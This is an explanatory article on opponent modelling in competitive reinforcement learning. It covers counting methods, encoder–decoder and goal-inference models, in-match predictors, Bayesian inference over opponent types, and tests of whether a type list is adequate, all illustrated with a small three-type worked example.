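# Opponent modelling in competitive reinforcement learning: explicit models and the agent's own value estimates as a signal of opponent type

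## What an opponent model is and why a learning agent might need one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. It tries actions and shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. In a competitive game, the reward also depends on an opponent with opposing interests, so the same move can win against one player and lose against another. An opponent model is a function that turns observed play into a prediction about the opponent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field by Albrecht and Stone (2018), lists the opponent's next action, current goal and general style of play among the things such a function can predict. The term comes from early work on chess and similar games, and many researchers still use it even when the other agent is a partner.

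### The two-player Markov game

The usual formal setting is the two-player Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. In each state s, the agent picks an action a and the opponent picks an action b. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a, b) then gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, b) gives the agent's reward. In a zero-sum game, the opponent receives the negative of that reward.

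Many games also hide part of the state. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) studies one in which two agents walk an 11-by-11 grid and compete for pieces of food. Neither agent can see through walls or beyond a fixed radius. An agent earns 1 for a piece it reaches alone and 0.5 if both arrive together. The formal description of such a game also needs an observation function for each player, which maps the true state to what that player sees.

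A policy π(a | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation; μ(b | s) will stand for the opponent's policy. The return is the total reward the agent collects from time t onwards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. An agent seldom knows either function, so it learns estimates of them. In many systems the estimates come from a separate neural network, the critic, which learns from the temporal-difference error:

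δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The temporal-difference error is positive when the reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds the critic's prediction, and negative when it falls short. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a multi-agent algorithm that uses this error to train both the critic and the policy. Training adjusts the critic's predictions to shrink the error and makes the policy more likely to choose actions with positive errors.

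V and Q average over both the agent's and the opponent's actions, so they depend on the agent's policy π and the opponent's policy μ, although the usual notation shows only π. If μ changes, the true values change too, and an estimate learned against the old opponent is out of date.

Write U(π, μ) for the agent's expected return when the two policies meet. A best response to μ is a policy that maximises U(π, μ). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy also has a guarantee attached: it secures the highest return that any policy can secure against the worst possible opponent. The exploitability of some other policy is how far it falls below that guaranteed level when the opponent knows it and responds best. (Murphy's formula averages this kind of shortfall over both players.)

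### Fixed opponents and moving ones

An opponent whose policy depends only on the current state, and never changes, needs no model at all. The agent can fold it into the environment by averaging over its actions:

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

R_μ(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) R(s, a, b)

The result is a Markov decision process, the standard problem for a single agent in an environment with fixed statistics, so any ordinary learning algorithm applies. The agent does not have to compute these sums, because the experience it gets from playing is already sampled from the averaged dynamics. By construction, the optimal policy of the folded problem is a best response to μ. Murphy uses the same step to describe self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the agent's own policy applied from the other side of the board.

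Once μ changes over time, P_μ and R_μ change with it, even though the rules of the game stay the same. The environment is then non-stationary, so the agent's earlier experience comes from a problem that no longer exists. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, treat this non-stationarity as what distinguishes multi-agent from single-agent learning. μ may change because the opponent is learning too, or because it switches between several ways of playing, as robot soccer teams do when they change formation to suit the match.

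Their survey sorts algorithms by how they handle this change. The simplest ignore it, treating it as noise. Others discard old data or prepare for one particular class of opponent. More sophisticated agents learn a model of the opponent, and the most sophisticated also allow for an opponent that is modelling them. Ignoring the change has long been common in practice. Murphy describes independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment and runs a single-agent algorithm. This is simple, but policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to increase return, are not guaranteed to converge even in games with two players and two actions each.

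### A running example

A small game makes the stakes concrete. In each round the opponent attacks, holds or raids. It belongs to one of three types, where a type is one of a set of possible opponent policies:

| Opponent type | Attack | Hold | Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Turtle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Raider | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent has three policies of its own, and must settle on one before it sees the opponent's action. Its chance of winning the round depends on both choices:

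| Agent's policy | Against attack | Against hold | Against raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Press | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Guard | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Folding each type into the environment gives the agent's win rate against it. For Counter against the Aggressor the sum is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64, and against the Turtle it is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46. The Raider always raids, so the last column carries over unchanged. The rest follow in the same way:

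| Agent's policy | Aggressor | Turtle | Raider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Press | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Guard | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Best response | Counter | Press | Guard |

An agent that ignores types can play the equilibrium of a single round, choosing Counter or Press with equal probability. This wins with probability 0.55 against attack, 0.55 against hold and 0.57 against raid. No policy can guarantee more than 0.55, because against an opponent that attacks half the time and holds half the time, Counter and Press each win with probability 0.55 and Guard with probability 0.45. The best responses to the Aggressor, the Turtle and the Raider win with probability 0.64, 0.64 and 0.80, so equilibrium play gives up nine percentage points of win rate against each of the first two and 23 against the Raider.

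This gap is the main argument for modelling opponents. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) makes the general argument that an equilibrium strategy does not use what the agent has observed about its opponent, though this information can be very useful against a suboptimal one. In the example, if the types are equally likely and the agent cannot tell them apart, its best single choice is Counter, with an average win rate of 0.58. An agent that always knew the type would average about 0.69.

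One argument against modelling opponents is that a best response to the wrong opponent can do badly. Counter falls to 0.40 against an opponent that always holds, so its exploitability is 0.15, and Press and Guard have the same worst case. An agent that expects strong, adaptive opponents may reasonably prefer the coin toss. It also may not need an opponent model to find a policy that is hard to exploit. Murphy reviews experiments on small board games with hidden moves in which well-tuned policy-gradient methods, with no opponent model, reached lower exploitability than several more specialised game-theoretic algorithms. However, those experiments measured exploitability, which is a different target from a high return against a particular opponent.

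### Where the idea came from

The oldest opponent model in the literature was a method for computing equilibria. George W. Brown proposed it in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation, and it became known as fictitious play. Two imaginary players play the same game repeatedly, and each picks the best action against the frequencies of the other's past actions. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the procedure works for finite two-player zero-sum games. The accumulated payoffs, divided by the number of rounds, give lower and upper bounds on the value of the game, and both bounds converge to it.

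The result is weaker outside zero-sum games. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, recounts that Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the players' beliefs never converge. Berger also notes that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas almost all later work has them update simultaneously, and that the order matters for some convergence proofs. In both versions, each player models the other as fixed while both keep adapting, so the model is wrong for most of the run.

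The same counting method can be used against real opponents. In the simplest version, which Ganzfried describes, the agent gives every action the same small starting count, adds one each time the opponent uses that action, and predicts with the normalised counts. If the starting count is 1 and the agent has seen an Aggressor attack eight times and hold twice, it predicts attack with probability 9/13, hold with 3/13 and raid with 1/13, and the best response is already Counter. Against a static opponent in a simple simultaneous-move game, the normalised counts converge to the true probabilities by the law of large numbers. The method fails when information is hidden. A poker player who folds never shows the card, so the agent cannot tell which card the decision was based on or which count to increase.

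In chess and similar games, the dominant technique is minimax search, which picks the move with the best outcome against a perfect opponent. Real opponents make mistakes, so Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, built alternatives on a model of imperfect play. In certain situations, these gained at least as much as searching one ply (a single move by one player) deeper. They also improved play against perfect opponents, which suggests that not all of the gain came from exploiting mistakes. Albrecht and Stone recount that by the 1990s, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch were learning a model of the opponent's own search in games such as checkers. Their program inferred how many moves ahead the opponent looked and how it weighed the features of a position, then used the best-fitting model in its own search.

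### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit model, such as Carmel and Markovitch's, is a separate component with its own output and usually its own training target. How the agent can use the model depends on that output. An action model gives probabilities for the opponent's next move, which a planner can use directly to compare courses of action. A goal model predicts what the opponent is trying to reach. Albrecht and Stone note that this helps with long-range planning but often doesn't determine the exact next move. A type model gives probabilities over a list of known policies, so the agent can look up a response it prepared in advance. Albrecht and Stone distinguish a type, which fully specifies the opponent's behaviour, from a class label such as "defensive", though an agent may respond to either in the same way.

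Petran and Edelkamp's system is a current example of a goal model. A neural network reads the agent's recent observations and outputs a heatmap of where on the grid the opponent is heading. After each episode, the system works out where the opponent actually ended up and uses that to label the training data. A second network, which estimates action values, takes the heatmap as input alongside the map. The module also made training more stable. Agents without it had failed training runs in three of the four configurations that used one-step temporal-difference learning, while agents with it never collapsed.

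An implicit model is information about the opponent that is stored in another part of the agent, such as its policy or value function, rather than in a separate prediction. Albrecht and Stone's examples include agents that learn which policy to follow from a library of expert policies. Each expert may work best against a particular opponent, so the choice of expert carries information about the opponent. An agent in the running example would have an implicit model if it tried all three policies and stayed with whichever won most often. It would end up playing Guard against a Raider without representing that the opponent raids.

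Some designs are close to the boundary between explicit and implicit models. Murphy describes one in which an encoder compresses the agent's history into a short vector, a decoder predicts the other players' actions from that vector, and the policy receives the vector as side information. The decoder makes the model explicit. If the design had no decoder and trained the vector only through the agent's rewards, any information the vector held about the opponent would be implicit.

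Albrecht and Stone observe that researchers can inspect an explicit model directly and reuse it with a different planner, whereas an implicit model may better exploit the overlap between modelling and planning because it merges the two. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) criticises both approaches. It argues that implicit methods produce policies with no explicit mechanism for adapting, during play, to an opponent unlike those in training. Explicit methods are more adaptive in theory, but they must learn to map a long history to an entire policy, and both are high-dimensional. A short list of opponent types makes the task much smaller. In the running example, the whole prediction is three probabilities that sum to one, and it is useful as long as the opponent is an Aggressor, a Turtle, a Raider or something close to one of them.

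## Predicting the opponent's next action or goal

With a short list of opponent types, an agent only has to predict which type it faces, but someone has to supply the list. Without a list, the agent can directly predict the opponent's next action or the goal behind its next several actions. Each predictor has an input, a target it learns to match, a loss that measures its error, and an output it passes to the rest of the agent.

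### Counting actions in each situation

The counting method from fictitious play keeps one tally for the whole game. A player that always attacks when ahead and always holds when behind may then look like one that attacks at random half the time. The obvious remedy is a separate tally for each situation x:

p(b | x) = (N(x, b) + 1) / (N(x) + |B|)

A simple predictor counts the opponent's past actions and estimates p(b | x) = (N(x, b) + 1) / (N(x) + |B|), where N(x, b) is the number of times the opponent has played b in situation x, N(x) is the number of times x has come up, and |B| is the number of possible actions. The input is the situation, the target is the action the opponent then took, and the output is a probability for every action. Without the added ones, the estimates are the observed frequencies N(x, b) / N(x), which minimise the average log loss, −log p(b | x), over the observed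 actions. Most neural predictors of actions minimise the same loss.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a situation. Albrecht and Stone point out that conditioning on too little of the history gives unreliable predictions, while conditioning on too much makes learning slow. If the agent conditions on the last n observations and each can take m values, it may need mⁿ separate distributions. In the running example, the opponent's last four actions give 3⁴ = 81 tallies, so after a hundred rounds the average tally holds little more than one observation. The problem is far worse on the sparser of the two food-collecting maps that Petran and Edelkamp use. An episode there lasts at most 50 steps, but two positions on 121 cells, with seven pieces of food that may or may not be gone, make nearly 1.9 million combinations before subtracting those the walls rule out.

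The formula gives every action the same probability in a situation that has never come up, so it cannot predict what the opponent will do there. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls the need for past records from the same state the method's major drawback. Albrecht and Stone describe several ways to address it. One program kept tallies for every subset of the most recent events and predicted from whichever subset gave the most certain forecast. Case-based methods use the most similar situations on record, but they need a measure of similarity, which usually comes from a designer who knows the game. A neural network doesn't need such a measure. It fits a single set of weights to all situations, so experience in one changes its predictions in the others.

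### Training on what the opponent sees, playing without it

A network still needs data about the opponent, and in many games the agent loses sight of it for long stretches. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by giving the predictor more information in training than it has in play. Their system, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), uses the encoder–decoder design described earlier. The encoder is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next. It reads only the agent's own observations and past actions, and outputs a vector zₜ. From that vector alone, the decoder tries to reconstruct what the opponent observes and does at the same step. Over an episode of H steps, the loss is

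L = (1/H) Σₜ [ (ô(zₜ) − oₜ)² − log p(bₜ | zₜ) ]

where oₜ and bₜ are the opponent's true observation and action, and ô(zₜ) is the reconstructed observation. The second term is the log loss again. During training the simulator supplies oₜ and bₜ. Afterwards the decoder is no longer needed, and the policy acts on the agent's own observation together with zₜ. The reinforcement-learning loss never adjusts the encoder, so only the prediction task shapes zₜ.

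Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in a cooperative game, a mixed one and a competitive one, with ten fixed policies for the other players in each. In the competitive game, the agent controlled a prey animal fleeing from three predators. They compared LIAM with two other agents. One had a recurrent policy but no separate model, so anything it knew about the other players was implicit. The other received the other players' real observations and actions during play. In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the fully informed agent than to those of the agent without a model. In the cooperative game, LIAM's decoder identified the partner's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps. Accuracy was lower in the other two games, where the agent could not always see the players it was modelling.

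In the cooperative game, returns depended heavily on what the decoder was trained to predict. They fell significantly when it reconstructed only the partner's actions or only the partner's observations, and fell furthest when it used no partner data and instead predicted the agent's own next observation and action. LIAM also needs the opponent's behaviour to affect what the agent observes. Otherwise the encoder can only learn an average over the opponents it trained with. Training also needs a record of what the opponent saw, which a simulator can provide but a real rival would not. The original version assumes that the other players' policies are fixed, but *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) adapts it to groups in which every agent is learning.

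Perhaps no single prediction target suits every game. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next action matters, whereas a chess player also needs some idea of the position several moves ahead. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this contrast to motivate a system with four encoders, one each for the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards. The policy learns how much weight to give each encoder. Across foraging, pursuit, a small poker game and simulated football, the mixture matched or beat existing methods and was more stable than using any single target.

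### Inferring a goal by swapping places

A goal summarises many future actions at once, but the agent seldom observes it. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, inferred it with the policy the agent already had. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, a single network takes in the state from one player's position, that player's goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. It outputs action probabilities and a value estimate. To choose a move, the agent enters its own position and goal. To interpret the opponent's last move b, it swaps the roles, entering the opponent's position and a candidate goal z. It then adjusts z to reduce

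−log π(b | s_other, z, z_self)

so that the move the opponent actually made becomes as likely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed during this step and only z changes, by ten small gradient steps per turn in most of the experiments. The output is the goal estimate, which the agent uses in its next decision.

The adversarial test of Self Other-Modeling was a crafting game on a small grid. The two players' recipes shared ingredients, and there were only enough for one player to finish. Agents using Self Other-Modeling won roughly 75 to 80% of games against each of three baselines, which won 15 to 20%. An agent that knew its opponent's true goal beat the Self Other-Modeling agents by a large margin, so better inference would have helped considerably. Across this game and two cooperative ones, the agent's final estimate of the other player's goal was correct in about 60 to 80% of episodes.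 In the crafting game, correct estimates usually settled within the first five steps.

In one of the cooperative games, two of the baselines learned to predict their partner's next action much better than chance, but the forecasts made no difference to which coins they took. Two players collected coins of three colours. Coins in either player's assigned colour raised the shared reward and coins in the third colour lowered it, but neither player knew the other's colour. The two baselines predicted the partner's next action with about 50% accuracy, out of five possible actions, yet they picked up as many coins of the third colour as of the partner's colour.

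Self Other-Modeling depends on the opponent behaving as the agent would if it had the same goal, so it could infer the wrong goal when an opponent pursues a familiar one in an unfamiliar way. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues add that the method needs a fixed list of possible goals, which many games do not provide.

### A predictor that learns between rounds

LIAM trained for at least 10 million time steps in each game, whereas the predictor in *Enhanced Rolling Horizon Evolution Algorithm with Opponent Model Learning* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) starts from random weights and learns during the match. The paper used FightingICE, a two-player fighting game with an annual AI competition. A program has under 17 milliseconds to choose among as many as 56 actions, and it sees the game 15 frames late. The paper's program chose actions by simulating short sequences of its own moves, and without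 an opponent model the simulated opponent stood still.

The predictor takes 18 numbers describing both fighters' health, energy, position and posture, and outputs a probability for each of the 56 actions. About a thousand weights connect the inputs directly to the outputs, with no hidden layer; larger networks performed worse. During the break of about five seconds after each round, the predictor trains on the opponent's actions from that round, and the program then discards the data. The predictor is therefore no help in the first round, but it adapts to an opponent that changes between rounds.

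Tang and colleagues trained this network in three ways. The supervised version minimised the log loss −log p(b | s). The policy-gradient version multiplied this loss by R, the discounted sum of the opponent's health lead from that point on. This raised the probability of actions that went well for the opponent and lowered the probability of those that went badly. The third version used Q-learning to estimate how much each action was worth to the opponent. Against five entrants from the 2018 competition, averaged over three characters, the planner won about 76% of rounds with no model, 88% with the supervised model, 90% with the policy-gradient model and 72% with a model that predicted random actions. The policy-gradient version came second of ten in the 2019 competition.

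The supervised model predicted the opponent's actions more accurately than the policy-gradient model, yet the planner played slightly worse with it. Tang and colleagues attribute this to powerful special moves that a fighter can seldom use. A model can miss nearly all of them and still be accurate overall, but the planner then keeps getting hit by the most damaging attacks. The policy-gradient model is better described as predicting what a dangerous opponent would do, which was more useful for planning in this game.

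### A heatmap of where the opponent is going

Petran and Edelkamp's experiments, from October 2026, test most directly when an opponent model is worth having. Their goal model, introduced earlier, learns to predict where the opponent is heading. It learns from hindsight labels, which the training program adds after each episode. The program labels each step with the cell where the opponent next collected food, or, for steps after its last piece of food, the cell where it finished. The labelling uses the opponent's true positions, which the agent does not see during play.

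The program then blurs each label into a small hill of probability, G, so that a near miss costs less than a distant one. The predictor is a transformer that reads up to 50 past observations, plus the changes between consecutive ones, which mark the cell where an opponent has just slipped out of view. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the predicted heatmap Ĝ, which gives a probability for every cell:

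L = Σ G(i, j) [log G(i, j) − log Ĝ(i, j)]

The sum runs over all cells (i, j) and is zero only when the heatmap matches the label. Petran and Edelkamp found that they had to train the predictor before the action-value network, on games between scripted players. When both started from scratch together, the early heatmaps were noise, and the action-value network learned to ignore them and rarely recovered.

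Petran and Edelkamp compared agents with and without the heatmap on a dense map, with five pieces of food close together, and a sparse map, with seven pieces spread out behind walls. The agents could see either 2 or 5 cells. The training targets were either one-step, like the temporal-difference error defined earlier, or three-step, which add up three actual rewards before relying on a value estimate. The researchers trained each configuration three times against a greedy forager, a scripted player that heads for the nearest food. Since the maps are symmetric, an even contest gives each player half the food, which Petran and Edelkamp call the game value.

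The training failures mentioned earlier all occurred in agents with one-step targets and no heatmap. On the sparse map, one run with the narrow 2-cell view collapsed outright, and all three runs with the wider view finished at 37 to 46% of the game value. On the dense map, all the runs with the narrow view finished at 47 to 68%. With the heatmap, no run on the dense map finished below 80%. Three-step training was more reliable for both kinds of agent. On the sparse map, agents with three-step training and the heatmap reached 95% of the game value with the narrow view and 99.9% with the wide one, compared with 77 to 88% without the heatmap. On the dense map, both kinds reached roughly the full game value, because losing one piece of food matters little when the next is close by.

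Petran and Edelkamp then tested the trained agents, with no further learning, against two other scripted players. A random forager picks a piece of food at random and sticks with it. A tracker sees the whole map, races to the food nearest the agent and waits there to deny it. They also repeated every test with the heatmap set to zero. The table gives the lead of agents with the heatmap over agents without one, in pieces of food per episode, on the sparse map after three-step training:

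| Opponent | Cells visible | Lead with heatmap | Lead with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager (used in training) | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager (used in training) | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager (new to the agent) | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager (new to the agent) | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker (new to the agent) | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker (new to the agent) | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

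The lead also holds against the random forager. The pre-training games included that player, so the result shows that the agent's policy transfers but not whether the predictor would. Against the tracker, the lead almost disappears. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that a forager's destination is a fact about the map that the agent does not know, whereas a tracker's destination depends on where the agent is going, which it already knows. With three runs per configuration, some of these numbers are very uncertain. The standard deviation is 0.31 for the random forager with the narrow view and 0.39 for the tracker.

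Blanking the heatmap eliminated the agents' lead in five of the six rows, so those agents were using the prediction as they played. But on the dense map with the narrow view and one-step targets, where training was difficult, agents with the heatmap led those without it by 0.57 against the greedy forager, and still led by 0.53 after blanking. Nearly all of that benefit had come during training, when the model helped the agent learn a sound policy that no longer needed the heatmap.

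It is less clear that predicting the opponent's goal stabilised the training. The predictor reads a history of observations that the comparison agents never received, and Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the history itself may be responsible. Some of the drop in the blanking test may also have occurred because the network never received an all-zero heatmap in training. Part of the lead also seems to have come from a weak comparison. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both kinds of agent a map of estimated food and opponent positions, the lead against the greedy forager on the sparse map shrank from 0.90 to 0.60 with the narrow view, and from 0.96 to 0.04 with the wide one. An agent with a wide view may need only a record of where things are.

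### Does better prediction give better play?

In the running example, suppose the opponent attacks with probability p and otherwise holds. Counter is the best response when p is above 0.5, and Press is best when it is below. If the true value is 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 is badly wrong, but the agent still chooses Counter. A forecast of 0.45 is much closer, but it leads the agent to choose Press, which lowers its win rate by three percentage points.

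An accurate forecast does limit how much the agent can lose by choosing the wrong policy. Suppose each policy's payoff varies by at most R across the opponent's actions, and the forecast assigns a total probability of at most ε to the wrong actions. The agent then underestimates the best policy's payoff by at most Rε and overestimates the chosen policy's payoff by at most Rε, so it loses at most 2Rε. Here R is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, which allows a loss of up to six points. A perfect forecast therefore guarantees a best response in a single round, but choosing a best response doesn't show that the forecast was good.

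Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured how well language models predict an opponent separately from how well they play. The models played repeated two-action hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's action and the hider by avoiding it. The opponents were programs with known action probabilities, so the researchers could score forecasts as well as payoffs. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good actions raised its average score as seeker against one adaptive opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match. A version trained on more detailed examples also played better, but its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always predicting a probability of one half. The forecasting test covered only six short matches, but the gap is large.

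They also found that correct information about the opponent does improve decisions. At each turn, they told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 what the opponent expected it to do next. GPT-5.4 then chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without this information, and its forecast error fell by about two thirds. But when it had to work out the opponent's expectation from the history of play, its estimates were worse than a constant guess.

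An agent that plans several moves ahead can do worse with a wrong model of its opponent than with no model. In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, Goodman and Lucas (2020) gave two planning algorithms deliberately inaccurate models in Ground War, a simple real-time strategy game about moving armies between connected points. They mainly varied the numerical advantage an opponent needs before it attacks. The first planner, like Tang and colleagues' program, was evolutionary and improved a whole sequence of moves by random mutation. A model that attacked only at odds of 10 to 1 helped it against opponents that attacked at 9 or 10 to 1, but against most bolder opponents it did better by assuming that the opponent would never move. The second planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the first move.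 Almost any model helped it in the same tests.

Fixed models did worse in a tournament against a wider range of opponents. The evolutionary planner won 57% of its games with no model and between 51 and 54% with one. The best tree search, which won 54.5%, also had no fixed model and chose the opponent's moves with the same search it used for its own. Goodman and Lucas suspected that the evolutionary planner did worse with a model because it relied on the model's predictions for four moves at a time. Planning only one move ahead reduced the harm from a wrong model but did not eliminate it, and they did not explain the rest of the difference.

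Tang and colleagues' planner, by contrast, gained about 12 percentage points from its supervised model. The most likely reason is that they retrained the model on the actual opponent after every round, whereas Goodman and Lucas kept their models fixed. Goodman and Lucas recommend giving an evolutionary planner no explicit opponent model when the opponent is unknown and computing time is limited.

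## Inferring which type or strategy the opponent is using

If an agent has a list of complete policies that the opponent might be following, it can often tell which one fits after only a few actions. Albrecht and Stone call this type-based reasoning and trace it to John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s on games in which players have private information. The list can come from an expert in the game, from models learned against earlier opponents, or from a program that generates plausible policies.

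### Bayes' rule over a list of types

The agent begins with a prior, which is a probability for each type before it has seen any play. Write β(k) for the current probability of type k, and μₖ(b | x) for the probability that type k plays action b in situation x. When the opponent plays b, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

β′(k) = β(k) μₖ(b | x) / Σⱼ β(j) μⱼ(b | x)

Each type gains or loses belief according to how probable it made the action that the opponent actually took. In the running example, with equal priors, three rounds go as follows:

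| Actions seen so far | Aggressor | Turtle | Raider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Attack | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Attack, attack | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Attack, attack, hold | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the last row, the Aggressor produces the sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the Turtle with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, a ratio of four to one. The Raider never attacks, so the first attack rules it out permanently.

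An attack is four times as likely from an Aggressor as from a Turtle, and a hold is four times as likely from a Turtle. The odds that the opponent is an Aggressor rather than a Turtle are therefore 4 raised to the number of attacks minus the number of holds. After eight attacks and two holds, the odds are 4,096 to 1, and the agent predicts another attack with probability 0.80, which is the Aggressor's true rate. The counting method, given the same ten rounds, predicts an attack with probability 9/13, or about 0.69. Bayes' rule is more accurate here because the list of types already includes the exact probabilities. Some methods covered later update the same kind of belief from the agent's returns instead of the opponent's actions.

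Equal priors are the obvious choice when the agent knows nothing about the opponent, though poker programs can learn a prior from past players. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, tested whether the choice of prior matters in 78 repeated two-player games with two actions per player. They gave the agent ten candidate types, one of them correct, and compared ten ways of setting the prior. The agent often identified the right type within three to five rounds and usually within 20, yet the prior still affected its payoffs long afterwards. Different priors led to different opening moves, and adaptive opponents' responses to those moves shaped the rest of the match. Priors that favoured the types the agent could earn most against gave it consistently higher payoffs than equal priors.

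### When beliefs give correct predictions

Albrecht and colleagues also proved that the agent's predictions eventually become correct if three conditions hold: the opponent keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and every type on the list starts with a positive probability. Let P_true be the real probability that play continues in a particular way from some point on, and P_belief the probability that the agent assigns to that continuation. For any ε above zero, there is a time after which

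(1 − ε) P_belief ≤ P_true ≤ (1 + ε) P_belief

for every continuation that can occur. The result extends a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to games whose state changes. The proof treats the environment as an extra player whose actions are the state transitions.

An agent can predict its opponent correctly without knowing the opponent's type. In one of their examples, the opponent cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, one type of opponent starts defecting forever with probability 0.5, and the other with probability 0.1. Suppose the priors are equal and the opponent retaliates after the first defection. The agent's belief that it faces the first type rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or five sixths, and stays there, because both types now defect in every round. The agent predicts the rest of the match perfectly without learning which type it faces. Knowing the type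 would matter only in a new match, where the agent would have to decide again whether to risk defecting.

The theorem fails if the opponent draws a new type each round. Suppose a coin toss each round picks between a type that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once both actions have appeared, each type has probability zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Albrecht and colleagues analysed an alternative that adds up a type's probabilities over the rounds instead of multiplying them, and it correctly learns the even split. But it can be wrong about an opponent that never changes. Against a true Aggressor in the running example, the Aggressor's total grows on average by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per round and the Turtle's by 0.32, so the belief in the Aggressor settles at 0.68 however long the match lasts. Albrecht and colleagues proved that the additive rule is correct if the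 types eventually stop randomising and stop choosing the same actions as one another, but Aggressors and Turtles keep doing both.

### When the true policy is not on the list

In practice, the hardest condition to guarantee is that the list contains the true policy. Suppose the opponent in the running example alternates between attack and hold. After each attack, the agent has seen one more attack than hold, so it assigns probability 0.8 to the opponent being an Aggressor and plays Counter. The opponent then holds, and Counter wins with probability only 0.40. After each hold, the counts are level and the agent is indifferent between Counter and Press. If it tosses a coin, it wins with probability 0.55. Its average win probability is therefore 0.475, below both the 0.55 it could guarantee by ignoring types and the 0.70 it could achieve by noticing the pattern.

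The belief can also become extremely confident when no type on the list is right. Against an opponent that attacks or holds at random with equal probability, the two counts drift apart by chance. A gap of ten is ordinary after 100 rounds, and it gives odds of 4¹⁰, over a million to one, in favour of whichever type is ahead. This particular mistake is harmless, because Counter and Press do equally well against such an opponent. But because the belief only compares the types on the list with one another, it cannot show that all of them are wrong.

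How much an incomplete list of types harms the agent depends on the task. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the opponent plays left, right, left, right, and the agent finishes its task as soon as it matches the opponent's move. If the agent's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right", both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right on the second move, so the agent finishes by then. If the list contains only "right, left, right, left", the agent picks the wrong side every time and never finishes, though it always expects to succeed on the next move.

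The list may not need to include the opponent's true type. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments by Samuel Barrett and colleagues in a grid-based pursuit game, where an agent played well without the true types as long as it had sufficiently similar ones. The list can also include a learning model, because a type can be any program that turns the history of play into action probabilities, including the counting methods described earlier. If the fixed types keep predicting badly, the agent's belief shifts towards the learning model as that model improves. For the alternating opponent, the learning model would need a separate tally for each previous move.

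### Testing the whole list

An agent can also check whether its list is adequate while it plays. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a statistical test of a single hypothesis about another agent's behaviour. A whole list becomes a single hypothesis when the agent averages the types' predictions using its current belief:

μ̂(b | x) = Σₖ β(k) μₖ(b | x)

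In each round, the test samples an action from the hypothesis, given the real history so far. It scores how well the real and sampled sequences fit the hypothesis. One score is the probability of the chosen action divided by that of the most likely action, averaged over rounds. To estimate how large a gap between the two scores chance alone would produce, the test samples more sequences, 50 in most of the experiments, and fits a bell curve that can be skewed. It rejects the hypothesis if the real gap is very unlikely under that curve. After a rejection, the agent can look for new types or fall back on a cautious policy such as equilibrium play.

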